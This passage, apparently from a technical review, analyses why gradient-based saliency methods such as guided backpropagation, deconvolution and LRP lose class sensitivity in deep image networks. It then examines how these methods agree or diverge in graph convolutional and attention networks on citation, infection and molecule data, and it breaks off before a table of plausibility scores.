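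After one or two layers, the two maps still differ in which input they rank higher. After three layers, both rank the first input higher, and the angle between them is almost zero.

The proof uses the widest angle between any two columns. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with sums of the old ones with non-negative weights. These sums lie between the old columns, so the widest angle can't grow. Sixt and colleagues show that it also can't converge to a value above zero, because its cosine would then have to increase by at least a fixed factor infinitely often, and a cosine can't exceed 1.

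The argument requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The last condition rules out matrices such as the identity, which changes nothing however many times it is applied.

Convolutional layers meet this condition only locally. Two units at distant positions draw on different patches, so their columns share no non-zero entries and are at right angles. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such pairs, and the strengths of distant regions can stay independent.

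A signal with both positive and negative entries can also point the opposite way along the common line. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw the whole LRP-α1β0 map change sign when they randomised the last layer, so they computed SSIM for both the map and its inverse and kept the higher value.

Two changes to the example show what speeds convergence up or slows it down.

| Matrices | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
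|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45° | 20° | 3° |
| With the identity added to each | 58° | 34° | 14° |
| With the upper right entry of each made negative | 98° | 102° | 102° |

Adding the identity matrix, a crude model of a residual connection, slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. With one negative entry in each matrix, the angle doesn't narrow at all. The same is true of the plain gradient, because its matrices contain the trained weights with their signs. Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, since a very long product of small random matrices also approaches rank one, but at the width of VGG-16's layers that would take many hundreds of layers.

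Sixt and colleagues tested how fast convergence is at realistic sizes by multiplying random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, treating each convolution as a 1 × 1 filter. With non-negative entries, the columns converged exponentially. After seven multiplications they were identical to within rounding error, even when half of the entries were zero. The six layers of the CIFAR-10 network could therefore be nearly enough for the columns to converge this closely under LRP-α1β0.

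Convergence also persisted when small negative entries were added. This led them to try LRP-α5β4, a version of LRP with a large negative part, which converged less but gave noisier maps. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only modified rule that passed their tests, and it also passes negative contributions back. Noise and class sensitivity seem to occur together in several of these methods, though DeepLIFT's results suggest that how a rule treats negative signals matters more than the noise.

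### Convergence without the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation. Their weight matrices keep their negative entries, and the step max(0, R) makes the backward pass non-linear, so no fixed matrix can represent it for every signal. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two methods needn't converge to rank one. Both did converge in the VGG-16 measurements, which needs another explanation.

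Deleting negative signals can make different signals more similar. The signals (2, −1, 1, −2) and (1, 2, −2, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Setting the negative entries to zero gives (2, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Without negative entries, two signals can't have a cosine similarity below zero, and it is above zero if both are positive at any unit.

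For deconvolution in a wide network with random Gaussian weights, one can calculate the effect exactly. If two signals have cosine similarity ρ before a ReLU, their similarity afterwards is

ρ′ = ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ (π − arccos ρ) ) / π

Multiplying by the next Gaussian weight matrix leaves the similarity unchanged on average, so the formula can be applied once for each ReLU. Starting from two unrelated signals, it gives:

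| ReLUs crossed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Under the plain gradient, the similarity stays at about 0 throughout. Both signals go through the same masks, and no step removes their negative parts.

The CIFAR-10 network has five ReLUs and VGG-16 has 15, so a random network with five should keep noticeably more of the difference between two signals than one with 15. The convergence is also much slower than for non-negative matrices. Going from five ReLUs to ten halves the remaining gap to 1, and going from ten to 15 shrinks it by less than half. Trained weights and max-pooling will change these figures, but the calculation shows that depth alone can make a deconvolution map insensitive to the class.

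The calculation also shows that a map can stop depending on the later layers without becoming a picture of the input. Without max-pooling, a deconvolution map contains no information about the photograph, so in this random network it looks like noise. After 15 ReLUs, that noise is nearly the same for every class.

### Alignment with each layer's input

Guided backpropagation ends up producing a picture of the input, which is how Zheng and colleagues explain its insensitivity. It recovers the input in a random network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the same recovery happens at each layer, and each step helps the next.

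To measure this, Zheng and colleagues used what they call cascade substitution. They applied a modified rule in the top N layers of VGG-16 and the plain gradient's rule in the layers below. Setting N = 0 gives the plain gradient, and using the modified rule in every layer gives the full modified method. For each N, they computed the cosine similarity between the map and the photograph, using ImageNet validation images.

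The similarity rose consistently with N for guided backpropagation, LRP-α1β0 and the threshold rule of Kim and colleagues. It rose with both random and trained weights, and was significantly higher with random weights.

The argument that alignment passes from layer to layer assumes that weight vectors are at right angles and equal in length. When measured, the random network's vectors nearly met both conditions, but the trained network's vectors overlapped more and varied more in length. This explains part of the gap between random and trained weights.

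In another variant, Zheng and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a middle layer with that layer's own activations, so the signal was already aligned with them before it was passed down to the image. The resulting maps resembled the photograph more than those from any of the modified rules.

These maps also show where a trained VGG-16 loses information. For a photograph of a bird among branches, the map starting from middle-layer activations kept the branches but lost the colours. A complete guided map lacks both the branches and the colours. Colour must therefore disappear in the bottom layers and the background in the higher ones.

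Cascade substitution comes close to testing the suggestion that differences between methods accumulate through depth. It starts from the plain gradient and applies the modified rule to one more layer at a time, and the map changes steadily. This shows that the rule's effects accumulate within a deep network. But the network has 16 layers throughout, so the experiment leaves open whether a network built with fewer layers would show a proportionally smaller difference.

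### The dispute over rank one

Zheng and colleagues present their account as a rival to the rank-one theorem. One of their objections is that the theorem can't be the general explanation, because it doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or the threshold rule, even though these methods behave very similarly to LRP. Sixt and colleagues had already conceded that the theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation.

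The other objection is experimental. If the lower layers have converged to rank one, changing the upper layers should at most rescale the map. On the alignment account, the map should survive only changes that preserve the alignment. Randomising the weights does preserve it, because random weights still point in all directions, so Zheng and colleagues deleted weights instead. They kept only 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each kernel in the convolutions.

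Deletion removed much more of the picture than randomisation did, which shows that the maps can be sensitive to the top layers. The usual randomisation test can't reveal this.

The experiment is weaker evidence against rank one, for two reasons. First, deleting most of the weights creates columns of zeros, which the theorem excludes. Second, the theorem applies to convolutions only position by position. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, 512 for each of 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid. Keeping 0.25% leaves about 63 of them, so some positions may receive little or no signal. The corresponding parts of the picture would then fade even if the direction at each position had fully converged.

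Zheng and colleagues also tested an idea from Binder and colleagues, that strongly active units preserve the map under randomisation. They started the backward pass in the trained VGG-16 from either the 10% of units in a layer with the largest activations or the 10% with the smallest non-zero activations. When the pass started in the bottom layers, the two sets of units gave maps that clearly differed in how much they resembled the photograph. This difference shrank to zero as the starting layer moved up.

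Strong activations therefore aren't needed to produce the picture from the top of the network. Convergence would also predict this result, because under convergence the starting point matters less the more layers the signal crosses. Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen the same thing by eye in AlexNet.

The two accounts can be reconciled, although the papers disagree. In the convergence account, different signals end up in one direction. For guided backpropagation, that direction is given by alignment: it is the direction of the layer's activations and finally of the image. For LRP-α1β0, the theorem explains convergence without requiring random or evenly spread weights. Alignment better explains guided backpropagation, because it applies to the actual rule and accounts for what the maps look like.

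Convergence through repeated deletion of negative signals needs several ReLU layers, but alignment can be strong after a single layer if that layer has many units for each input dimension. A shallow network with few units therefore provides poor conditions for both mechanisms.

### Maps as a record of what the network used

If the map doesn't depend on the class, it needs another interpretation. Zheng and colleagues propose that it shows which information from the input the network uses, but they don't treat its values as importance scores.

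They tested this by feeding guided maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 (92.47% accuracy) as if the maps were photographs. They rescaled each map to the range of the original image and compared how much each unit before the last layer contributed to the class score for the two inputs. The result is 1 if each unit's contribution is the same for both inputs, and it falls below 0 if the total difference exceeds the total size of the contributions for the original image.

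The results formed two clusters. In the first, the map alone led to nearly the same contributions as the photograph, while in the second it led to very different ones. The network made more mistakes on images in the second cluster, so the maps contain information related to how reliable a prediction is.

The experiment doesn't show that the missing information caused the mistakes. An unusual photograph could produce both a poor map and a wrong prediction. A guided map is also quite unlike the training photographs, which may explain some of the difference in contributions.

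### Class sensitivity and agreement between methods

Losing the influence of the class has a direct effect on whether two methods agree. Suppose guided backpropagation returns one fixed map u for every class of an image, while the plain gradients for the K classes are all at right angles to each other. The squared cosine similarities between u and the K gradients then add up to at most 1. Their root mean square is therefore at most

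1/√K

This is 0.32 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The fixed map can closely match one class's gradient, but it must then be perpendicular to the gradients of the other classes.

Gradients for related classes, such as two breeds of dog, are unlikely to be at right angles in a trained network, so the real limit is looser. The limit is also for signed maps compared by direction, and maps of absolute values can agree much better because both methods may highlight the same object. The CIFAR-10 network also differs from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in its number of classes, which still affects how far apart the methods can be on average.

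## Two-layer graph networks on citation data

A standard GCN has one ReLU layer, no max-pooling and at most seven classes on the usual citation graphs, so it lacks much of what makes saliency methods differ on VGG-16. Llorente and colleagues ran the four methods on such networks and found that they identified the neighbours that matter to a document's classification about equally well. For the GCN, much of this agreement follows from how the network averages over neighbours, although Llorente and colleagues suspected that the small depth was the reason. For deconvolution, the averaging explanation holds at any depth.

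### Networks, data and saliency scores

Llorente and colleagues trained one network with two GCN layers and another with two layers of GATv2, a later version of GAT. Each network has a single ReLU layer between its graph layers. Besides Cora, they used CiteSeer and PubMed, citation graphs that Kipf and Welling had also used. The accuracies below are for networks with self-loops.

| Graph | Documents | Links | Words | Classes | GCN accuracy | GAT accuracy |
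|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A document's neighbours here are all the documents up to two links away, since these can affect its class scores. A neighbour's saliency score is the mean absolute derivative over its words for the predicted class, on a scale from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad averages the signed derivatives over the noisy copies before taking absolute values. The order matters because derivatives of 0.5 and −0.5 in two copies average to 0, while their absolute values average to 0.5.

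Each document needs its own backward pass, because if two documents share a neighbour and one pass starts from both, the neighbour gets the sum of two derivatives that can't be separated by prediction. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) call this gradient mixing in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. They avoid it by dividing the graph into clusters, copying the missing neighbours back in at the borders, and explaining one document from each cluster at the same time.

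### Scoring a map by deleting neighbours

Some researchers test saliency methods on synthetic graphs in which only certain nodes determine the class. Llorente and colleagues object that a network may have learned to use other nodes than the intended ones. They instead delete neighbours and look at what happens to the prediction:

1. Take a test document and sort its neighbours by saliency score, leaving out any with a score of zero.
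2. Delete the top 10% and run the network again, then the top 20%, and so on until all of them are gone. The document itself always stays.
3. Compare each new prediction with the original one, whether or not the original was correct.

Loyalty is the share of documents that keep their predicted class after deletion. For example, if deleting the top 10% changes the predicted class of 150 documents out of 1,000, loyalty at that step is 0.85. With a good map, the loyalty curve drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The other three scores differ in the order of deletion, the quantity measured, or both.

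| Score | Neighbours deleted first | Quantity measured | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | highest-scoring | share of documents that keep their class | lower |
| Inverse loyalty | lowest-scoring | share of documents that keep their class | higher |
| Loyalty probabilities | highest-scoring | average change in the probability of the original class | higher |
| Inverse loyalty probabilities | lowest-scoring | average change in the probability of the original class | lower |

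The inverse scores are included because ordinary deletion removes the least important neighbours last, when the graph has already lost so much that their own effect is hard to see.

The probability scores address a different problem, that removing a document's neighbours often leaves its predicted class unchanged. With self-loops, the GCN still uses a document's own words after all its neighbours are removed, and on Cora it then gives 73% of the documents the same class as before. For these documents, the class alone reveals little about the neighbours, but the probability may still change.

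### Results with self-loops

The table gives the areas under the curves on Cora, in the order loyalty (L), inverse loyalty (I), loyalty probabilities (LP) and inverse loyalty probabilities (IP).

| Method | GCN: L | I | LP | IP | GAT: L | I | LP | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
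| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The last two methods are specific to graphs. GNNExplainer uses gradient descent to learn a score for each node that reflects how much the prediction depends on it. PGExplainer trains a separate model to weight the edges, and Llorente and colleagues assign each edge's weight to its source node.

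GNNExplainer and PGExplainer show that the deletion scores can separate good rankings from bad ones. On the GCN, loyalty ranges from 0.74 for GNNExplainer, the best score, to 0.88 for PGExplainer, while the four gradient-based methods lie within 0.01 of each other. PGExplainer's loyalty and inverse loyalty are equal, as expected from a ranking unrelated to importance. The gradient-based methods are better than GNNExplainer at finding neighbours that hardly affect the probability (0.09 against 0.15).

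The plain gradient and guided backpropagation also score nearly the same on the other two graphs. With self-loops, there are 24 comparisons between the two methods, covering three graphs, two networks and four scores. Their values match to two decimals in 22 comparisons and differ by 0.01 in the other two.

SmoothGrad is less consistent. It matches the plain gradient in 10 of 12 comparisons on the GCN, but in only two of 12 on the GAT. Most of the GAT differences are 0.01, and the larger ones are all on Cora, where SmoothGrad does worse.

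The biggest exception is the inverse loyalty of the GCN on CiteSeer, which is 0.96 for SmoothGrad and 0.86 for the other three methods. The table may contain a copying error, because 0.86 is also the ordinary loyalty of those three methods, and all four methods have the same inverse loyalty probabilities there (0.07). If the figures are correct, the three methods are much worse than SmoothGrad at finding the least important neighbours.

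Two methods can have equal deletion scores and still produce different maps. Each may do better on different documents while their averages match, or they may order neighbours differently where the order doesn't affect the prediction. Llorente and colleagues did not report rank correlations between the methods, which would have compared the maps directly.

### Why the methods are close in a GCN

The derivation in this part is a calculation based only on the definitions of the GCN and the four methods, not a finding of Llorente and colleagues.

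Take a document k and one class. Let w be the list of weights that connect the hidden units to that class, which is one column of W₁. Let Dᵢ be the mask of ones and zeros that records which hidden units are active at node i. By the chain rule, the plain gradient at the words of neighbour j is

Σᵢ Âₖᵢ Âᵢⱼ W₀ Dᵢ w

Each term corresponds to a route through the graph, from k to an intermediate node i in the upper layer, through the ReLU at i, and then from i to j in the lower layer. With self-loops, i can also be k or j.

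The signal that arrives at node i before the ReLU is Âₖᵢ w. Since Âₖᵢ is never negative, the signal is negative exactly where w is negative, at every node. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution therefore remove the negative entries of w at every node, which is equivalent to replacing w with its positive part, w⁺. Deconvolution also leaves out the masks.

SmoothGrad keeps w but averages the masks. Let Pᵢ be the mask in which each one or zero gives way to the share of noisy copies with that unit active. The network has only one ReLU layer, so averaging the gradient is the same as averaging the masks. All four methods then have the form

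Σᵢ Âₖᵢ Âᵢⱼ W₀ vᵢ

and differ only in the vector vᵢ.

| Method | vᵢ |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Dᵢ w |
| SmoothGrad | Pᵢ w |
| Guided backpropagation | Dᵢ w⁺ |
| Deconvolution | w⁺ |

For deconvolution, vᵢ is the same at every node, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is

(Â²)ₖⱼ W₀ w⁺

where (Â²)ₖⱼ is the entry for k and j in Â multiplied by itself. The vector W₀w⁺ is the same for every neighbour. Taking the mean absolute value multiplies all the factors (Â²)ₖⱼ by one positive number, and the ranking of neighbours depends on the graph alone. (The only exception is W₀w⁺ = 0, where every score is zero.)

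### A path of three documents

Suppose document 1 has a link to document 2, which has a link to document 3. With self-loops, the values of dᵢ are 2, 3 and 2. The entries of Â are then 1/2 for documents 1 and 3 with themselves, 1/3 for document 2 with itself, and 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 for each link. To explain document 1, add up the routes to each document:

| Words of | Via document 1 | Via document 2 | Total, (Â²)₁ⱼ |
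|---|---|---|---|
| document 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| document 2 | 0.204 | 0.136 | 0.340 |
| document 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Deconvolution ranks document 2 above document 3 for every choice of weights, class and set of words. Dividing the scores by the largest one gives the map (1, 0.82, 0.40) both before and after training. Deconvolution's neighbour scores would completely fail the parameter randomisation test, because replacing all the weights does not change this normalised map.

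An indirect link can count for more than a direct one. Suppose k and a direct neighbour both have dᵢ = 10 and no neighbour in common. The neighbour's factor is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.02. A document two links away from k with dᵢ = 2, reached through a document with dᵢ = 3, has a factor of 1/(3√20) ≈ 0.075.

### Where the other methods can differ

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation give the same ranking as deconvolution if the same hidden units are active at all the intermediate nodes. Dᵢ is then the same mask at each of these nodes, so it factors out of the sum in the same way. Adjacent documents plausibly have similar masks because each hidden unit's sum is an average over a neighbourhood, and adjacent neighbourhoods overlap. In the path, the sum at node 1 uses the words of documents 1 and 2, and the sum at node 2 uses the words of all three.

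Part of the ranking doesn't depend on the masks. If k can reach a group of documents only through one node i, each document j in the group has a gradient of Âₖᵢ Âᵢⱼ W₀ vᵢ, in which only Âᵢⱼ varies between documents. Every method therefore ranks these documents in the same order, from the fewest links to the most, unless W₀vᵢ is zero and they all score zero.

Elsewhere the methods can give different results, even on the path of three documents. In one example, the vocabulary has two words, A and B, and the network has one hidden unit for each. Each unit has a weight of 1 for its own word, a weight of 0 for the other, and a bias of −0.1. Document 1 contains only B, document 2 contains neither word, and document 3 contains only A. The output weights are w = (3, −1).

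At node 1 only the unit for B is active, and at node 2 both are. The gradients at the words (A, B), and the resulting scores before rescaling, are:

| Method | Document 2 | Score | Document 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.41, −0.34) | 0.37 | (0.50, −0.17) | 0.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | (0.41, 0) | 0.20 | (0.50, 0) | 0.25 |
| Deconvolution | (1.02, 0) | 0.51 | (0.50, 0) | 0.25 |

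Guided backpropagation ranks document 3 first, while the other two methods rank document 2 first. Deletion supports ranking document 2 first, because the class score falls from 0.05 to −0.90 without document 2 but only to −0.40 without document 3. The disagreement between the methods shows that a single ReLU layer doesn't guarantee the same ranking. The shared path weights make agreement likely, but how likely depends on how similar the masks are in the trained network.

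Deconvolution and guided backpropagation have the same reported value in all 48 comparisons, across networks with and without self-loops, including the GAT. This agreement is closer than the derivation predicts, since the two formulas differ by the masks and an occasional difference of 0.01 would be normal. A programming error could explain the exact match. If the code applied deconvolution's rule to the signal after the ReLU mask instead of before it, the result would be guided backpropagation. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but it would be easy to check for the GCN, since ranking neighbours by (Â²)ₖⱼ takes no saliency software.

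More importantly, the check would also show how much the gradient-based maps depend on the trained weights. If the deconvolution scores are genuine, a ranking that ignores those weights reached a loyalty of 0.79 on Cora, against 0.80 for the plain gradient. Most of the gradient-based maps' deletion performance would then come from the links between documents, and very little from what the network learned about words.

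### Related results for the plain gradient

Without the ReLU, the plain gradient would rank neighbours by the graph alone as well. *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) gives the formula for a GCN of L layers without ReLUs. In the notation used here it is

softmax( Âᴸ X Θ )

where Θ is the product of all the weight matrices. The gradient of a class score at neighbour j is (Âᴸ)ₖⱼ times one column of Θ, which is the same column for every neighbour. This linear model is a serious competitor to the GCN. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, found that removing the ReLUs did not reduce accuracy in many applications. If the ReLU adds so little to the predictions, the differences between saliency methods that arise there may be small too, though equal accuracy doesn't prove it.

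The linear case also reveals a weakness that all four methods share. Neighbour j's contribution to the score is (Âᴸ)ₖⱼ times the weighted sum of its words. The gradient leaves those words out, so two documents in equivalent positions get equal saliency scores even if one contains every word typical of the class and the other contains none. The methods agree partly because they all ignore this difference, which may be one reason why GNNExplainer has better loyalty.

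The same matrix powers appear in research on over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes in a graph network. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) takes a linear network and divides each node's influence on a target by the total influence of all nodes. The weights cancel, leaving only a power of the adjacency matrix. For networks with non-linear layers, *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) uses powers of the normalised adjacency matrix to prove an upper bound on the size of the derivative. This bound doesn't determine how the nodes rank, because a node's derivative can be far below its bound.

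In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) handle the ReLUs by assuming that every path through the network's units is active with the same probability. They define one node's influence on another as the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pairs of input and output features. Under their assumption, they show that the expected influence in a GCN with L layers follows a random walk of L steps from the target node. At each step, the walk is equally likely to stay where it is or move to any one of the node's neighbours.

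Their theorem applies to a GCN that divides by the size of the neighbourhood, and they find that Kipf and Welling's version gives slightly different path weights. On the path of three documents, a two-step walk from document 1 ends at documents 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.417, 0.417 and 0.167. The corresponding entries of Â² are 0.417, 0.340 and 0.167.

Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of the influence in GCNs with two, four and six layers trained on Cora, and the maps looked much like those of the random walk. This supports the idea that the graph largely determines the plain gradient in trained networks, although the comparison was only by eye. The proof also has a gap, because it calculates the expected derivative and then uses it as the expected absolute derivative. The two can differ because positive and negative derivatives cancel in an average.

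### More layers

For deconvolution, the two-layer result extends to a GCN of any depth. The proof is by induction, working down from the class score.

Suppose that, after the ReLU step at some layer, the signal at each node i is (Âᵐ)ₖᵢ v, where v is one list of non-negative numbers shared by all nodes. This is true at the top hidden layer, with m = 1 and v = w⁺. Passing the signal through the next layer's weights W and over the links gives node j

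Σᵢ (Âᵐ)ₖᵢ Âᵢⱼ W v = (Âᵐ⁺¹)ₖⱼ W v

Because (Âᵐ⁺¹)ₖⱼ can't be negative, deleting the negative entries replaces Wv with its positive part at every node. The signal therefore has the same form as before, with m + 1 in place of m. There is no ReLU at the input, and after L layers the gradient at neighbour j is (Âᴸ)ₖⱼ times a fixed vector that is the same for every neighbour.

Even in a 50-layer GCN, the deconvolution map of neighbours would therefore depend only on the links. The vector over words depends on the weights, but it is the same for every neighbour. For the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, each added layer brings another set of masks that can vary between nodes, so the two-layer formula no longer applies.

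### Attention networks

The argument fails for a GAT because the network computes its averaging weights from the features, so the graph alone no longer determines the path weights. The part of the derivative that runs through the attention weights can also be positive or negative, and it varies from node to node. The signals reaching different nodes are therefore no longer multiples of a single vector, so deleting negative entries can remove different units at different nodes.

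If we hold the attention weights constant, most of the argument still applies. With one set of attention weights per layer, deconvolution gives neighbour j the corresponding entry of the product of the two attention matrices, times a fixed vector. The attention weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative. Xu and colleagues similarly describe influence in attention networks as a biased random walk, in which some steps are more likely than others. The ranking then depends on what the network learned, but in nearly the same way for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. This would explain why the three methods give such similar results on the GAT.

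SmoothGrad varies the attention weights more than the other methods do, since each noisy copy of the input has different ones. Its deletion scores differ from the plain gradient's much more often on the GAT than on the GCN. This is consistent with attention being the cause, but the deletion scores alone don't establish it.

### Networks without self-loops

Llorente and colleagues also trained the networks without self-loops, and the gradient-based methods then missed many important neighbours. This is because, without self-loops, the intermediate node i in the same formula can't be k or j. A direct neighbour j therefore has a non-zero factor only if some third node links to both k and j, forming a triangle. Otherwise every term is zero, so all four methods give the neighbour a score of zero.

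On the path of three documents, the factors for document 1 become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so document 2, its only direct neighbour, gets a score of zero. Yet deleting document 2 cuts document 1 off from both document 3 and its own words, which can reach it only by going to document 2 and back. The zero is correct for document 2's words, which have no effect on document 1's class. But the test deletes the whole node with its links, and the derivative with respect to a node's words can't measure the effect of that deletion.

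To see how much the methods miss, Llorente and colleagues deleted every neighbour with a non-zero score and compared the resulting loyalty with the loyalty after deleting all neighbours.

| Network without self-loops | Neighbours with a non-zero plain gradient deleted | All neighbours deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| GCN, PubMed | 0.76 | 0.43 |
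| GAT, Cora | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GAT, PubMed | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For the GCN, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation have the same values as the plain gradient, as the formula predicts, because the graph determines which neighbours score zero. The neighbours that remain can still pass a document's own words back to it, which helps to explain why 61% of the Cora documents keep their class. When all neighbours are removed, no words reach the document. The network's output then depends only on its biases, so every document gets the same class, and 0.17 is the share of documents that already had that class.

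The gap is far smaller for the GAT, probably because of attention. When a GAT updates a direct neighbour j, it uses j's features to weight each of j's own neighbours. Those features also enter the hidden features of the target document k, which help set the attention weights in the second layer. The derivative is therefore usually non-zero even without a triangle. It is zero if j and k have no neighbours except each other, because a softmax over a single option is always 1.

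GNNExplainer's curve also stops falling at 0.61 on Cora's GCN, and Llorente and colleagues point out that the method trains its node scores by gradient descent. PGExplainer scores edges, and its curve falls to 0.17. Because PGExplainer's curve can fall much further than the others, its loyalty score is hard to compare with GNNExplainer's. PGExplainer's loyalty of 0.76 looks better than the plain gradient's 0.81, but its inverse loyalty is worse, at 0.73 against 0.90.

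The problem barely shows in test accuracy. Removing self-loops lowers the GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 0.81 to 0.80 and leaves it at 0.78 on PubMed. Llorente and colleagues advise against gradient-based explanations for any graph network without self-loops. This advice is well founded for GCNs, but their figures show a much smaller loss for GATs, and none on PubMed.

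## Other graph networks: molecules, synthetic graphs and deeper models

Saliency methods nearly agree on citation graphs, but not in every graph network. On some synthetic graphs, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation rank nodes in almost opposite orders, even in a GCN with two graph layers. The size of the disagreement doesn't consistently rise or fall with the number of layers.

### An infection that spreads in one step

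In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network to predict each person's state after a disease spreads for one step. Each node is a person who may be sick and may be immune, and each directed edge is a contact that may be virtual. A sick person infects a neighbour unless the contact is virtual or the neighbour is immune.

The model has a single graph layer but more than one ReLU. The layer first updates each edge using its own features and those of the two people it connects. It then pools each person's incoming edges and updates that person. Both updates use small networks with ReLUs, so the backward signal from a prediction to a neighbour passes through at least two ReLU masks.

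In their detailed pictures, Baldassarre and Azizpour keep the signs of the derivatives and show every feature separately, instead of combining them into a squared norm. They compared the methods on individual predictions, without numerical scores:

- For a healthy person who becomes infected, the plain gradient gives a high score to that person's own initial state. Guided backpropagation picks out the sick neighbour but gives the contact between them very little importance.
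- For an immune person who stays healthy, the plain gradient is negative at the "immune" feature. Guided backpropagation highlights a sick neighbour instead.
- For an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, the plain gradient and LRP both mark immunity as important, while guided backpropagation leaves it out.

In the last two examples, the negative evidence is the reason for the prediction.

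Whether guided backpropagation loses this evidence depends on how the network computes its answer. Let s stand for a neighbour's sickness and m for a person's own immunity, both between −1 and 1, and compare two small networks:

- network A: ReLU(s − m + 3)
- network B: ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(m + 1) + 3

Both networks compute s − m + 3 over this range. At s = m = 1, the plain gradient is (1, −1) for both. Guided backpropagation also gives (1, −1) for network A, because the signal at its only ReLU is positive. It gives (1, 0) for network B, because the signal at the second ReLU is negative. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore get different guided maps.

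The deletion test that Llorente and colleagues used on citation graphs would miss much of this disagreement. It ranks only the neighbours and never removes the document itself, but in the infection examples the methods differ mainly in how much importance they give a person's own features.

The pooling step matters as well. When a person had two sick neighbours and the network used max-pooling, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP all found only one of them. With sum pooling, they found both. (Sum pooling had its own problem, since many small contributions could add up to a wrong prediction.)

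### Signs and edges in molecules

Baldassarre and Azizpour also predicted how well about 1,000 organic molecules dissolve in water. Their networks had three to five graph layers, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. If every edge update and node update contains one ReLU, the backward signal crosses roughly six to ten masks. These networks would make a useful comparison with image classifiers, but the published solubility maps use only LRP.

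The LRP maps gave positive scores to OH groups, which make a molecule more soluble, and negative scores to non-polar aromatic rings, which make it less soluble. A mean absolute derivative drops the sign, so it can't separate these two effects. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution may lose the evidence from the rings altogether. The choice of method could therefore matter more here than in a ranking of unsigned neighbour scores.

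An atom's features also describe different kinds of properties, such as its element, number of hydrogens and valence. Baldassarre and Azizpour recommend looking at each feature separately instead of combining them into a node score. Even then, a derivative can be hard to interpret. For example, the derivative with respect to "is carbon" describes the effect of making an atom slightly more like carbon, which is physically impossible.

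A bond has its own features, so it can get a saliency score directly. In a citation graph, links have no features, and the derivative with respect to the documents' words gives them no score. One alternative is to differentiate with respect to the links, as entries in the adjacency matrix. This derivative measures the effect of making a link slightly stronger or weaker. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) classes methods that use it as gradient-based.

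Deletion scores are also harder to use for molecules, because removing an atom can produce a different compound or no valid compound. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore altered a molecule by hand, first changing single carbon–oxygen bonds to double bonds and then removing oxygen atoms, so that each version remained chemically valid.

Researchers can also test a map on a task where a program can compute the right explanation. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted common saliency methods to graphs and tested them this way. According to a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), they recommend class activation mapping (CAM) for GCNs, and integrated gradients where CAM doesn't apply. CAM multiplies each node's final features by the class weights. It has no backward pass through the graph layers,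 so it doesn't need a ReLU rule.

### Scores on planted patterns

In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) report scores for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. They trained eight kinds of graph network on six synthetic tasks, most of which involve a pattern planted in a random graph. They didn't test SmoothGrad or deconvolution.

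Their plausibility score is the probability that a randomly chosen node from the expected explanation has a higher saliency score than a randomly chosen node outside it. A random ranking scores about 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and a completely reversed one scores 0.

The table gives one plausibility value per class for their GCNs. The ReLU count assumes one ReLU after every hidden layer, including the fully connected layers on top. A dash marks a class where Longa and colleagues discarded the maps because all the nodes had nearly the same score.

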